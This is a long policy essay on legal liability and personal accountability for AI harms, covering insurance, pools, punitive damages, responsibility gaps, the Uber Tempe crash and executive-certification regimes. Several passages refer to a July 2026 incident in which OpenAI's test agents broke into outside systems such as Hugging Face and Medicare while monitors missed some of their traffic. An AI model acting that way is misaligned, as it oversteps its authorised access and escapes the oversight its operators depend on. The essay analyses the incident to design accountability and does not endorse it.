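Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the calculation already assumes that the firm pays whenever harm occurs, even if nobody proves fault. Under a negligence rule, the firm would owe nothing if it took the precaution and a court accepted this as reasonable care. It would then save the full $20 million it expects to pay otherwise, which is still too little to make the precaution worthwhile.

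Strict liability helps when the company is rich and fault is hard to prove. If the firm had $20 billion but victims could prove negligence only one time in five, skipping the precaution would cost it an average of 1% × $20 billion × 1/5, or $40 million, and it would still skip it. Under strict liability, taking the precaution would save the firm $160 million, so it would take it. A court must still be able to establish that the firm's system caused the harm, and legislators must decide which activities are dangerous enough to justify the rule.

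### Compulsory insurance

If the firm had to insure against the whole $20 billion, a premium that matched the risk would be $200 million without the precaution and $40 million with it, so the firm would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $160 million. Insurance of only $4.25 billion, on top of the firm's own $2 billion, would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile, but it could leave victims with up to $13.75 billion in uncompensated losses.

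Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took them. Charging every firm the same premium would make matters worse, since a firm would save nothing by being careful and would no longer risk its own assets. Insurers would therefore need access like that of the embedded evaluators, or reliable reports from them. They would also need claims data, which is scarce for catastrophes that have not happened yet.

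The size of the risk is another problem. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. If no insurer will offer $20 billion of cover, a law requiring firms to buy it would amount to a ban. That might be the right result for a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause, but legislators should choose it deliberately.

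### Nuclear-style pools

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly addresses the shortage of insurance cover for American nuclear operators. Each operator must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed maximum for each reactor. The Act also caps the industry's total liability. Hilbert mentions this pool as one model for AI.

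If ten AI firms had $2 billion each and all had to contribute everything they had after a $20 billion accident, the victims would receive full compensation. But the firm with the dangerous model could still lose only $2 billion, so the precaution would save it only $16 million. The nine other firms would save the other $144 million, so they would have a strong reason to insist that it take the precaution or to pay for it themselves.

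An insurance pool needs members that can inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded a body to do this. AI developers would be reluctant to show rivals how they train models, so they would probably need a neutral inspector. They would probably also need clear permission under antitrust law. The pool would have only about five frontier laboratories, and a careful firm might object to paying for a careless one. Charging firms with poor safety records more would partly answer this objection.

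### Punitive damages

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. In this example, they would achieve nothing after a $20 billion catastrophe, because the firm would already have lost everything. They could be more useful after a smaller accident that the firm survives. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using them this way, so that a company pays after a near miss for the much larger harm it risked.

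Suppose the same precaution also cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. With ordinary compensation, this saves the firm another $8 million, for a total of $24 million, and the firm still declines to take the precaution. If a court awarded $425 million for the smaller accident, the firm would instead save 8 percent of $425 million, or $34 million, on that accident. Together with the original $16 million, this would just cover the precaution's $50 million cost.

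| Arrangement for the $2 billion firm | What it saves by taking the $50 million precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability | $16 million | No |
| Full insurance at a premium that matches the risk | $160 million | Yes |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Pool of ten firms | $16 million, and $144 million for the others | Only if the others insist or pay |
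| Strict liability, with $425 million for the smaller accident | $50 million | It breaks even |

Courts would need to estimate the larger harm that a small accident might have become, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malice or similarly serious misconduct. Plaintiffs can meet that standard. According to Hilbert, a jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages against them in a case over social media design. But a developer that merely skipped a worthwhile precaution would often avoid punitive damages unless legislators changed the standard.

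### Irreversible harm and useful products

The main objection to relying on liability is that it comes too late. Compensation cannot help people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there may be no solvent company to pay it. Even ordinary cases can take years, during which a developer may replace its models several times.

Supporters reply that liability works mostly by making companies more careful before any harm occurs, and that an insurer can demand better safeguards before it agrees to cover a training run. Courts can also order a company to change its conduct, which is what LASST is seeking. These are good answers for harms that a company or its insurer could pay for, but they are much weaker for larger harms, because once a company stands to lose everything, greater liability doesn't deter it further. Preventing those harms depends more on audits and on someone having the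 power to stop a dangerous run.

Liability could also deter useful products. Suppose an AI medical assistant prevents $300 million of harm a year and causes $50 million, while its developer earns $40 million from it before claims. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the product, although patients as a whole would be much worse off without it.

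The developer could raise its price, since hospitals gain far more from the assistant than they pay, but this works less well for an open-weight model that people download for free. A negligence rule would also protect a careful developer, but patients harmed by its assistant would receive nothing. The American fund for vaccine injuries offers a compromise. It is financed by a tax on each dose and compensates people without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would pay victims quickly and keep useful products available. However, careful and careless developers would pay the same under a flat tax, so the rate would have to rise with the harm that each developer's models cause.

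## The argument that a natural person should be culpable

When a company pays damages or a fine, the people who made the dangerous decision may lose nothing. Some scholars therefore argue that a human being should be to blame when an AI system does wrong, regardless of what the company pays. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that every harmful action by an AI system should have a culpable natural person behind it.

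### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Courts cannot deter or punish an AI system as they can a human being.
2. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.
3. People with power over an AI system will take more care if they have to answer for it personally.
4. Therefore, for every action an AI system takes, some human being should be culpable.

If the premises are all true, lawmakers have a good reason to make the people who control AI systems answer for what those systems do, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. A person can control a system, take every reasonable precaution and still see it do harm. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that somebody behind every harmful action has enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. Most of the dispute concerns this assumption.

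Culpability is different from answerability. Somebody is answerable for a system if they have to explain what it did, hand over the records and make sure the fault is repaired. They can have these duties without having done anything wrong, as a restaurant owner does when an inspector finds a broken fridge.

### What UNESCO's recommendation requires

The weaker claim that a natural or legal person should be responsible has much wider official support. In its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, UNESCO told member states that "ultimate responsibility and accountability must always lie with natural or legal persons" and that they should not give AI systems legal personality. A company is a legal person, so a state could follow this wording and never blame a human being. UNESCO also asks states to ensure that responsibility for any stage of a system's life can be attributed to "physical persons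 or to existing legal entities", which again includes companies.

One passage sounds closer to the stronger claim, because it states that AI cannot replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". But it comes from a section on human oversight, where that term covers public oversight as well as supervision by individuals. The recommendation is also not binding.

UNESCO's first draft (2020), prepared in September, included a clause against delegating responsibility to an AI system, according to the text quoted in a forum post, *Legal personality & AI systems*. The adopted paragraph omits that clause and adds the word "ultimate". The change seems to let a hospital hand a task to an AI system, provided that a person or company remains ultimately responsible.

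### Bryson's case against punishing AI

*How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), is a source for the view that a human being, rather than a company, should answer. It argues that a legal person must be able to know the law and carry it out, and that the law's penalties must dissuade it from doing wrong. AI fails the second condition. Prison deters human beings because they dread isolation, lost status and the loss of years from a short life. A programmer could fit a robot with a bomb that explodes whenever somebody leaves the robot alone for five minutes, but this would not make the rest of the robot dread being alone.

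Bryson applies the same reasoning to companies. She thinks treating a company as a person works only to the extent that the people who really control it suffer when it does wrong, which is why shell companies are useful to criminals. She therefore argues that whoever chooses to let an AI system operate autonomously should go to jail or pay the fine if the system breaks the law. She also wants developers to document how they built and trained each system, and to keep secure logs of what it perceived and decided, so that courts have evidence against the person in charge.

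She holds that the human who answers for a system must be the one who controls it, so her position does not support a rule that would accept any available human. She also says that the users whom the law can hold accountable may be "human or corporate", which brings her closer to UNESCO than her remarks about jail suggest.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Andy Masley objects that AI does not need to fear punishment, because punishment is only a means to better behaviour and often a clumsy one. Engineers can watch a machine constantly, alter it or replace it, which would be wrong to do to an employee. A motorist who kills someone may eventually drive again with the same habits, whereas a company can change every self-driving car in its fleet.

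The argument for personal culpability is about the person who has to decide to read the logs, pay for the retraining and take the system out of service in the meantime. Masley is right that the system itself can improve without dreading anything, but being able to correct it does not give anyone a reason to do so promptly. OpenAI, for example, could inspect and stop its agents throughout July 2026 but was slow to notice what they were doing.

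### Fines and personal risk

Whether a company treats a fine as a mere cost depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that launching a model before its safety tests are complete would earn a company $300 million. The fine for doing so is $500 million, and the regulator catches one offender in five. The expected fine is

0.2 × $500 million = $100 million

so the company gains $200 million on average by launching. It would lose on average only if the fine exceeded $1.5 billion. The premise about fines is therefore true of small or rarely imposed ones rather than of fines in general, although raising them stops working once a company cannot pay.

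Few managers would approve the launch for a $1 million bonus if they faced a one-in-five chance of prison, and their employer cannot serve the sentence for them. But the employer can often pay their fines and legal costs unless the law forbids it, so personal fines may be a weaker deterrent than they seem.

The premise that personal risk makes people careful holds only for those who can affect what the system does. A junior engineer who could go to prison for the actions of agents she has no power to stop can still find another job, or avoid learning anything that might later be used to show she knew of a problem. Avoiding that knowledge would make everyone less safe, because supervisors and regulators depend on people to notice and report problems.

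### The responsibility gap

People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, the manufacturer cannot foresee what such a machine will do and so lacks the control needed to deserve blame. Society then has to either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap".

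Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer did not choose the target, the commanding officer could not predict the choice, and punishing the weapon would not make it suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody ought to be responsible for deaths in war.

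*The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends the problem to AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But complete control is too strict a test of culpability. A contractor who blasts rock beside a road without closing it is plainly to blame, even though they cannot predict where each fragment will land.

Several philosophers therefore look for blame at an earlier point. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) cites Deborah Johnson's view that responsibility gaps will arise only if designers allow them. Henrik Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. People already judge drunk drivers this way. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he was sober enough to make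 a choice before he started drinking, and he knew then that he would drive home.

The reply works well when the earlier decision was bad. Suppose instead that a hospital's managers adopt a diagnostic system after thorough trials. The doctors used to make three fatal errors per 100,000 patients, and the system makes one. Among a million patients, the system's errors kill ten people, whereas the doctors' would have killed 30. A rule that some human must be culpable for every harmful action would require ten findings of blame for a decision that saved 20 lives. The managers should have to explain each death and look for a remedy, but they did nothing that deserves punishment.

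The July attack poses a different difficulty because, if OpenAI's account is right, no single person clearly had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. By that account, the staff who saw the early warning signs were not the leaders who could have kept the tests switched off. Somebody may still have been at fault for running a company in which warnings did not reach the people who could act, but an investigator would have to prove that separately.

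Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies them to drone swarms in emergencies. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Convicting somebody would address the first gap but might widen the others, since a defendant facing prison has good reason to explain as little as possible.

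### Many contributors

Even when several people have been careless, each person's fault may look too small for the harm that followed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. An agent's action can result from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model generated, the tools it used and messages from other agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single logical end.

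A simple model shows why individual blame becomes thin. Suppose that a disaster happens only if five people all make a mistake on the same day, and that each makes one on a tenth of days, independently of the others. Someone who knows that she has made her own mistake would put the chance of disaster at

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Punishing her as though she had knowingly caused the disaster would misjudge what she did. Punishing all five in the same way would repeat the error, and letting all five go would leave the victims without an answer.

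The best reply is that a manager above the five may deserve more blame than the people whose mistakes came last. A manager who knew that each safeguard failed one day in ten, or that all five people relied on the same faulty report, could see a danger that none of them could. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents* likewise suggests that blame could shift towards people who ran their agents under negligent policies. It also warns against blaming leaders simply because an accident happened "on their watch". Seniority shows that someone had power, but a court still needs evidence of what they knew and how they used that power.

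Sometimes no culpable person can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. This is a practical problem that no theory of blame will solve.

### The moral crumple zone

A rule that requires a culpable human also tempts people to blame whoever is nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator instead protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

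Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early press coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged the level because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe involved in the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account concentrated on them and neglected the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions in which they worked.

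Operators can end up in this position in various ways. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of soldiers who work with AI, describes some who understood the situation but felt like cogs in a machine, and others who had to decide too fast or had the wrong information. In a civilian example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job is now to catch such errors. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator is often the most visible person and the easiest to sue, but often not the most culpable.

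Even an attentive operator may add nothing to the outcome. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room operator whose alarm is much better than they are at detecting faults. To minimize expected costs, the operator should always do what the alarm indicates. The model then gives the operator no causal responsibility for the outcome, because any operator would have done the same. If the alarm is wrong and the operator follows it, blaming the operator means punishing them for following the correct policy. Responsibility for the outcome belongs with whoever chose the alarm and decided that a human should sit beside it.

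### The Uber crash in Tempe

The first death involving a self-driving test car led to a criminal case that illustrates the crumple-zone theory. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the automated system was driving and that a human operator sat in the driver's seat.

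The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or where she was going, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. The authorities said Vasquez was watching a television programme on a phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's messaging software on a work phone while the programme played on a second phone on the passenger seat.

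| Who | Contribution, mainly as the NTSB found it | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Failed to watch the road, which was the main cause | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023; three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | Had inadequate safety procedures, oversaw its drivers poorly and switched off the emergency braking | Prosecutors declined to charge the company |
| Arizona's transport department | Did not supervise the tests of automated cars sufficiently | None |
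| Herzberg | Crossed outside a crosswalk | None |

Prosecutors had originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a more serious offence. At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Evidence supports the lawyer's point. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, and that the testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. *What's my role?* (2024) adds that Uber did not monitor whether its drivers were paying attention, because it underestimated how far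 people relax when they trust an automated system.

Vasquez was culpable for something under the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge. She had a simple duty, she could have braked, and the NTSB judged her failure to be the main cause of the crash. The people who removed the second driver and disabled the braking also had control, and their decisions affected every car in the programme, but none of them was charged. *What's my role?* treats Uber's test unit as a single institution when it assigns responsibility, because nobody has published which individuals made the decisions. It also notes that the unit was under pressure to deliver and discouraged its staff from raising safety concerns, which might have reduced the blame that some of them deserved.

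The case therefore satisfied the demand for a culpable human but did little to serve its purpose. The prosecution gave future backup drivers a reason to watch the road, but it gave executives hardly any reason to keep a second driver in the car. It might even have reassured them that the driver would take the blame.

Defenders of personal culpability can answer that this is an argument for charging the right people. A prosecutor who looked at the decision to deploy would ask who approved the single-driver policy, what they knew about drivers' attention and whether anyone had warned them. This is a good answer, but it depends on records of who made each decision, and companies have little reason to keep records that could help send someone to prison. Legislators would have to require such records and match each person's liability to the authority they actually hold.

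### Company responsibility or compensation without blame

One alternative is to hold only the company responsible. A company has more money than its employees, owns the records and can change its procedures. Many failures are also failures of the whole organisation, as the lost warnings at OpenAI seem to be. If each employee made a small and understandable mistake, penalising the company may fit the facts better than looking for one person to blame.

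Holding only the company responsible works least well when somebody knowingly takes a serious risk. A chief executive who suppresses a test result can leave with a large payment before the company is fined, and the shareholders who bear the cost of the fine may never have known about the test. Many areas of law, however, already combine company responsibility with personal culpability.

Another alternative is to compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. New Zealand has done this for people injured in accidents since the 1970s, and it still prosecutes crimes separately. A similar fund for AI would pay victims quickly, like the American fund for vaccine injuries, and engineers might speak more openly to investigators if compensation did not depend on someone admitting fault. But a bereaved family that received only a payment would not learn whether anyone had done wrong.

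### Legal personality and the digital peculium

A more radical proposal would make the AI system a legal person that could own property and be sued. Some scholars compare this to the peculium of Roman law, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The slave could trade with the fund, and the master's liability for those trades was generally limited to the fund's value. Under a "digital peculium", an AI agent would have its own fund, and people it owed or harmed would claim against that fund.

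Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a fund of $50,000 and the agent causes a loss of $2 million. The victim receives 2.5 percent of the loss, and the company that profited from the agent keeps the rest of its money. Bryson thinks the harm to society from letting companies shed responsibility this way would far outweigh any benefit. A law could require a larger fund, but it could just as well require the company to insure the agent directly.

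Karsten Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a version with more protection. Each AI system would work through an operating company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company that is under human control and bears ultimate liability. Brensing also cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who observe that agents could sue and be sued in their own names only if they had assets that a court could seize. Brensing is an independent researcher who runs a project on rights for advanced AI, and a pilot using limited companies in the EU is still under development. His design keeps the human responsibility that legal personality might seem to replace, as long as the holding company actually pays.

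Antonia Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that because law is a human construction, legislators can attach legal responsibility to an AI system whether or not it "really" acts in the way a person does, and that opponents of AI responsibility often mistakenly assume otherwise. Legislators can also hold the system and the humans responsible together, so that people cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the system. *Legal personality & AI systems* makes a related point against UNESCO's ban, that a company is itself "some sort of artificial agent".

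Waltermann shows that AI personality is possible and need not shield anyone from liability, but whether it is useful is a separate question. If the humans behind an agent remain fully liable, making the agent responsible too adds little for its victims. If there is no one behind the agent, a fund in its name could at least pay them something. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that, in such cases, third parties and the state may need ways to hold an AI system itself to account. This is a reasonable argument for letting courts seize the assets of abandoned agents, which legislators could allow without calling the agents persons.

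### People want to punish AI but doubt that it would work

The public seems to have conflicting views about this. Lima and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a short story about harm in medicine or war. The wrongdoer was an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants rated the wrongdoer on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

| Rating | AI program or robot | Human |
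|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment deserved | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines moderately, although they judged the machines barely aware of what they had done. They doubted that punishment would deter the machines (an average of −0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or satisfy the wish for retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), although machines could not pay compensation without them.

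Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 244 people chosen to reflect the population and found similar results. Participants who thought punishment would deter a machine tended to want more punishment, but the relationship was modest. Some participants assigned no punishment. The study is weak evidence about how people would react to an attack like the one in July, because its stories were short and invented and it predates the agents that now work for hours without supervision.

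Still, the results suggest that a digital peculium would not satisfy the public, which wants wrongdoing punished and opposes giving machines property. They also give some support to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want somebody punished but nobody is a suitable target. This gap makes the moral crumple zone more dangerous, because a prosecutor under public pressure may charge whoever was closest to the machine. Participants also spread responsibility among the people and companies connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer and supervisor. The study did not test whether punishing them would reduce the wish to punish the machine.

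### Answerability for everything, culpability for fault

The claim that some human should be culpable for every action of an AI system fails. In the hospital example, it would mean punishing people for a decision that saved lives. In a case like the Uber crash, prosecutors can satisfy it by convicting the person with the least influence over the design. Courts would also have to assume the fault they are supposed to establish.

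A narrower claim still holds. For everything an AI system does, some identified natural person should be answerable, and anyone at fault should also be culpable. The table applies the main proposals to an agent that causes a $2 million loss and has $50,000 of its own.

| Arrangement | What the victim can recover | If everyone took proper care | If a manager ignored a clear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
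| Some human is always culpable | Nothing, unless the law adds compensation | Somebody takes the blame anyway | The manager or a convenient subordinate takes the blame |
| Only the company is responsible | $2 million, if the company is liable and can pay | Nobody takes personal blame | Nobody takes personal blame |
| Compensation without blame | Up to $2 million from a fund | Nobody takes personal blame | Nobody takes personal blame |
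| The agent has its own assets | $50,000 | Nobody takes personal blame | Nobody takes personal blame |
| A named person answers, with culpability for fault and company liability | $2 million, if the company is liable and can pay | The named person explains and repairs | The manager is culpable |

UNESCO's wording would let a company be the answerable party, which is usually enough for compensation. A natural person is better for explanation and repair, because a company can truthfully say that no one person knew the whole story. If one person's job had been to know what OpenAI's agents were doing and to decide whether the tests continued, that person would have had a reason to ask about the 4 July outage before anyone restarted the agents.

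Fault should include earlier decisions, such as deploying a system without reasonable tests or leaving a supervisor without the information, authority or time to intervene. It should also include deliberately avoiding knowledge, since otherwise executives would be safest asking no questions. The answerable person should not be culpable merely for holding the post, because companies would then fill it with somebody expendable.

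This arrangement cannot help when an agent's owner has died or disappeared. Because there may be nobody left to name after an agent causes harm, somebody has to be named before it starts work, along with a successor to take over or shut it down.

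## Legal ways to make a named person answerable

Legislators could build on existing law to make a person answerable for an AI system. American food and drug law, American securities law, British financial regulation and ordinary criminal law all hold individuals accountable for what happens inside a company. They differ in how the individual is chosen and what must be proved.

| Device | Person it reaches | Duty | State of mind required | Defence | Maximum penalty |
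|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Any officer with authority to prevent or correct the violation | Prevent violations and promptly correct any that occur | None | The officer was powerless to prevent or correct it | For a first food or drug offence, a year in prison and a fine |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company | Certify each annual and quarterly report | For the crime, knowledge that the report is false or incomplete | An honest belief that the report was accurate | 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful |
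| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | The manager whom the regulator approved for that area | Take reasonable steps to prevent a breach | None beyond carelessness | The steps were reasonable | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |
| Criminal recklessness | Anyone who took the risk | Avoid serious and unjustified risks | Awareness of the risk | The person did not see the risk, or had good reason to take it | Depends on the offence, and often includes prison |

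### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of what it shipped was adulterated or misbranded. A jury could not agree whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves from bad drugs, so the law may put the risk on people with a responsible share in the business.

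The Court set out the test more fully in United States v. Park (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the government wrote to Park about both. His staff told him that the vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in 1972, they found rodents again. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

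The Supreme Court held that prosecutors need to show only that an officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Park said he had relied on subordinates he trusted, but the trouble in Philadelphia had already given him reason to doubt his system. AI executives have now had a similar warning. Before July 2026, a chief executive might have believed a report that test agents could not reach the internet. After the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, it would be much harder to defend accepting such a report without checking it.

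However, the doctrine requires a criminal offence, and the state frontier AI laws rely on civil penalties against developers. A legislature would first have to make it a crime, for example, for a company to let its AI agents break into other people's computers, and then extend liability to the officers who could have prevented it.

Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, and there is little good evidence of how it affects behaviour. Under it, Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months in prison, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but one of the two judges in the majority thought the doctrine required at least negligence. Three executives of Purdue Frederick also pleaded guilty under the doctrine in 2007, for misbranding the painkiller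 OxyContin, and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million. Punishing them was evidently not enough to reform the business, because the related company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2020 to federal crimes that had begun in 2007.

### Executive certification

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify personally that, to their knowledge, its financial reports contain no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the controls that produce the company's figures.

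Both signatories know in advance that they are responsible for the accounts, but they can still claim that they were deceived. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him. A judge in a later civil case, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

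*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. But they more often improved their figures by changing real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, which auditors find harder to challenge. Certification was only one of many reforms in the Act, so the study cannot isolate its effect.

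*The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) also offers some evidence about people's willingness to serve. It found that after the Act, insurance premiums for directors and officers doubled and directors' pay rose, especially at smaller companies. Companies still filled their boards, but they recruited fewer serving executives and more lawyers, consultants and retired executives.

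An AI version could require a chief executive to certify every quarter that training environments are isolated from the internet, that monitors cover a stated share of agent activity, and that the company has reported every serious incident it knows about. At OpenAI, an executive who had to certify the monitors' coverage in July would have had a strong reason to ask how much traffic they missed. Certification works less well for broad claims, because nobody can honestly certify that a general-purpose agent is safe, and a lawyer would soon make such a statement too vague to be false. Quarterly certification also can't stop a dangerous run that is already under way.

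### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to discipline senior bankers because decisions had passed through so many committees that nobody appeared responsible for them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, deals with this problem before anything goes wrong:

1. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. Banks and other large firms also draw up a map to show that no important area lacks a manager.
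2. A regulator decides whether each person is fit for the role before they start.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that area and asks whether they took the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in their position.
4. If they did not, the regulator can fine or ban them. The firm may not pay the fine for them.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. The regulator did not have to prove that he expected the failure. The same reasoning could apply to an AI executive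 who accepted an engineer's word that a test network was sealed.

The regime has produced few fines against senior managers. Its supporters can argue that it works mainly by making managers ask more questions. They can cite a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, in which about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

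Evidence that people refuse these posts is mostly anecdotal. In 2014 the press reported that a director of HSBC's British bank was resigning over the planned rules, which at that stage would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped that reversal of the burden of proof before the regime had fully taken effect. The resignation suggests that capable people may object more to having to prove their innocence than to having a written list of duties, but a single case is weak evidence.

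### Criminal recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced criminal law in many American states, treats people as reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Nobody has to be appointed to a role in advance, but prosecutors have to prove what the defendant was thinking, which usually means finding a message, a recording or a witness.

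Prosecutors had unusually good evidence against Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, after an explosion at one of its West Virginia coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. He had received daily reports of safety violations and recorded many of his own telephone calls. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, and an appeals court accepted that reckless disregard of those rules could count as wilful. But the jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, and he received only a year in prison.

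Without such records, prosecutors often pursue lower-ranking employees. Eleven workers died on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the same month as the Massey explosion. Prosecutors charged BP's two senior supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. A jury acquitted one supervisor of a remaining pollution charge, and the other pleaded guilty to it and received probation. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but none of its senior executives faced charges over the deaths. The prosecution of the Uber backup driver in Tempe was similar. Such cases show that scapegoating is a real danger, but not how often it occurs.

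The wider research gives little reason to expect prison alone to deter corporate crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the available studies and found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions on their own. Combinations of measures, such as inspections backed by penalties, looked more promising.

Existing hacking law is also a poor fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only for somebody who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a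 charge over these attacks.

Others want to treat the agents' behaviour as the company's own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession. But that substitution adds a human being who knew about the break-in while it was happening, and there was no such person in the actual case.

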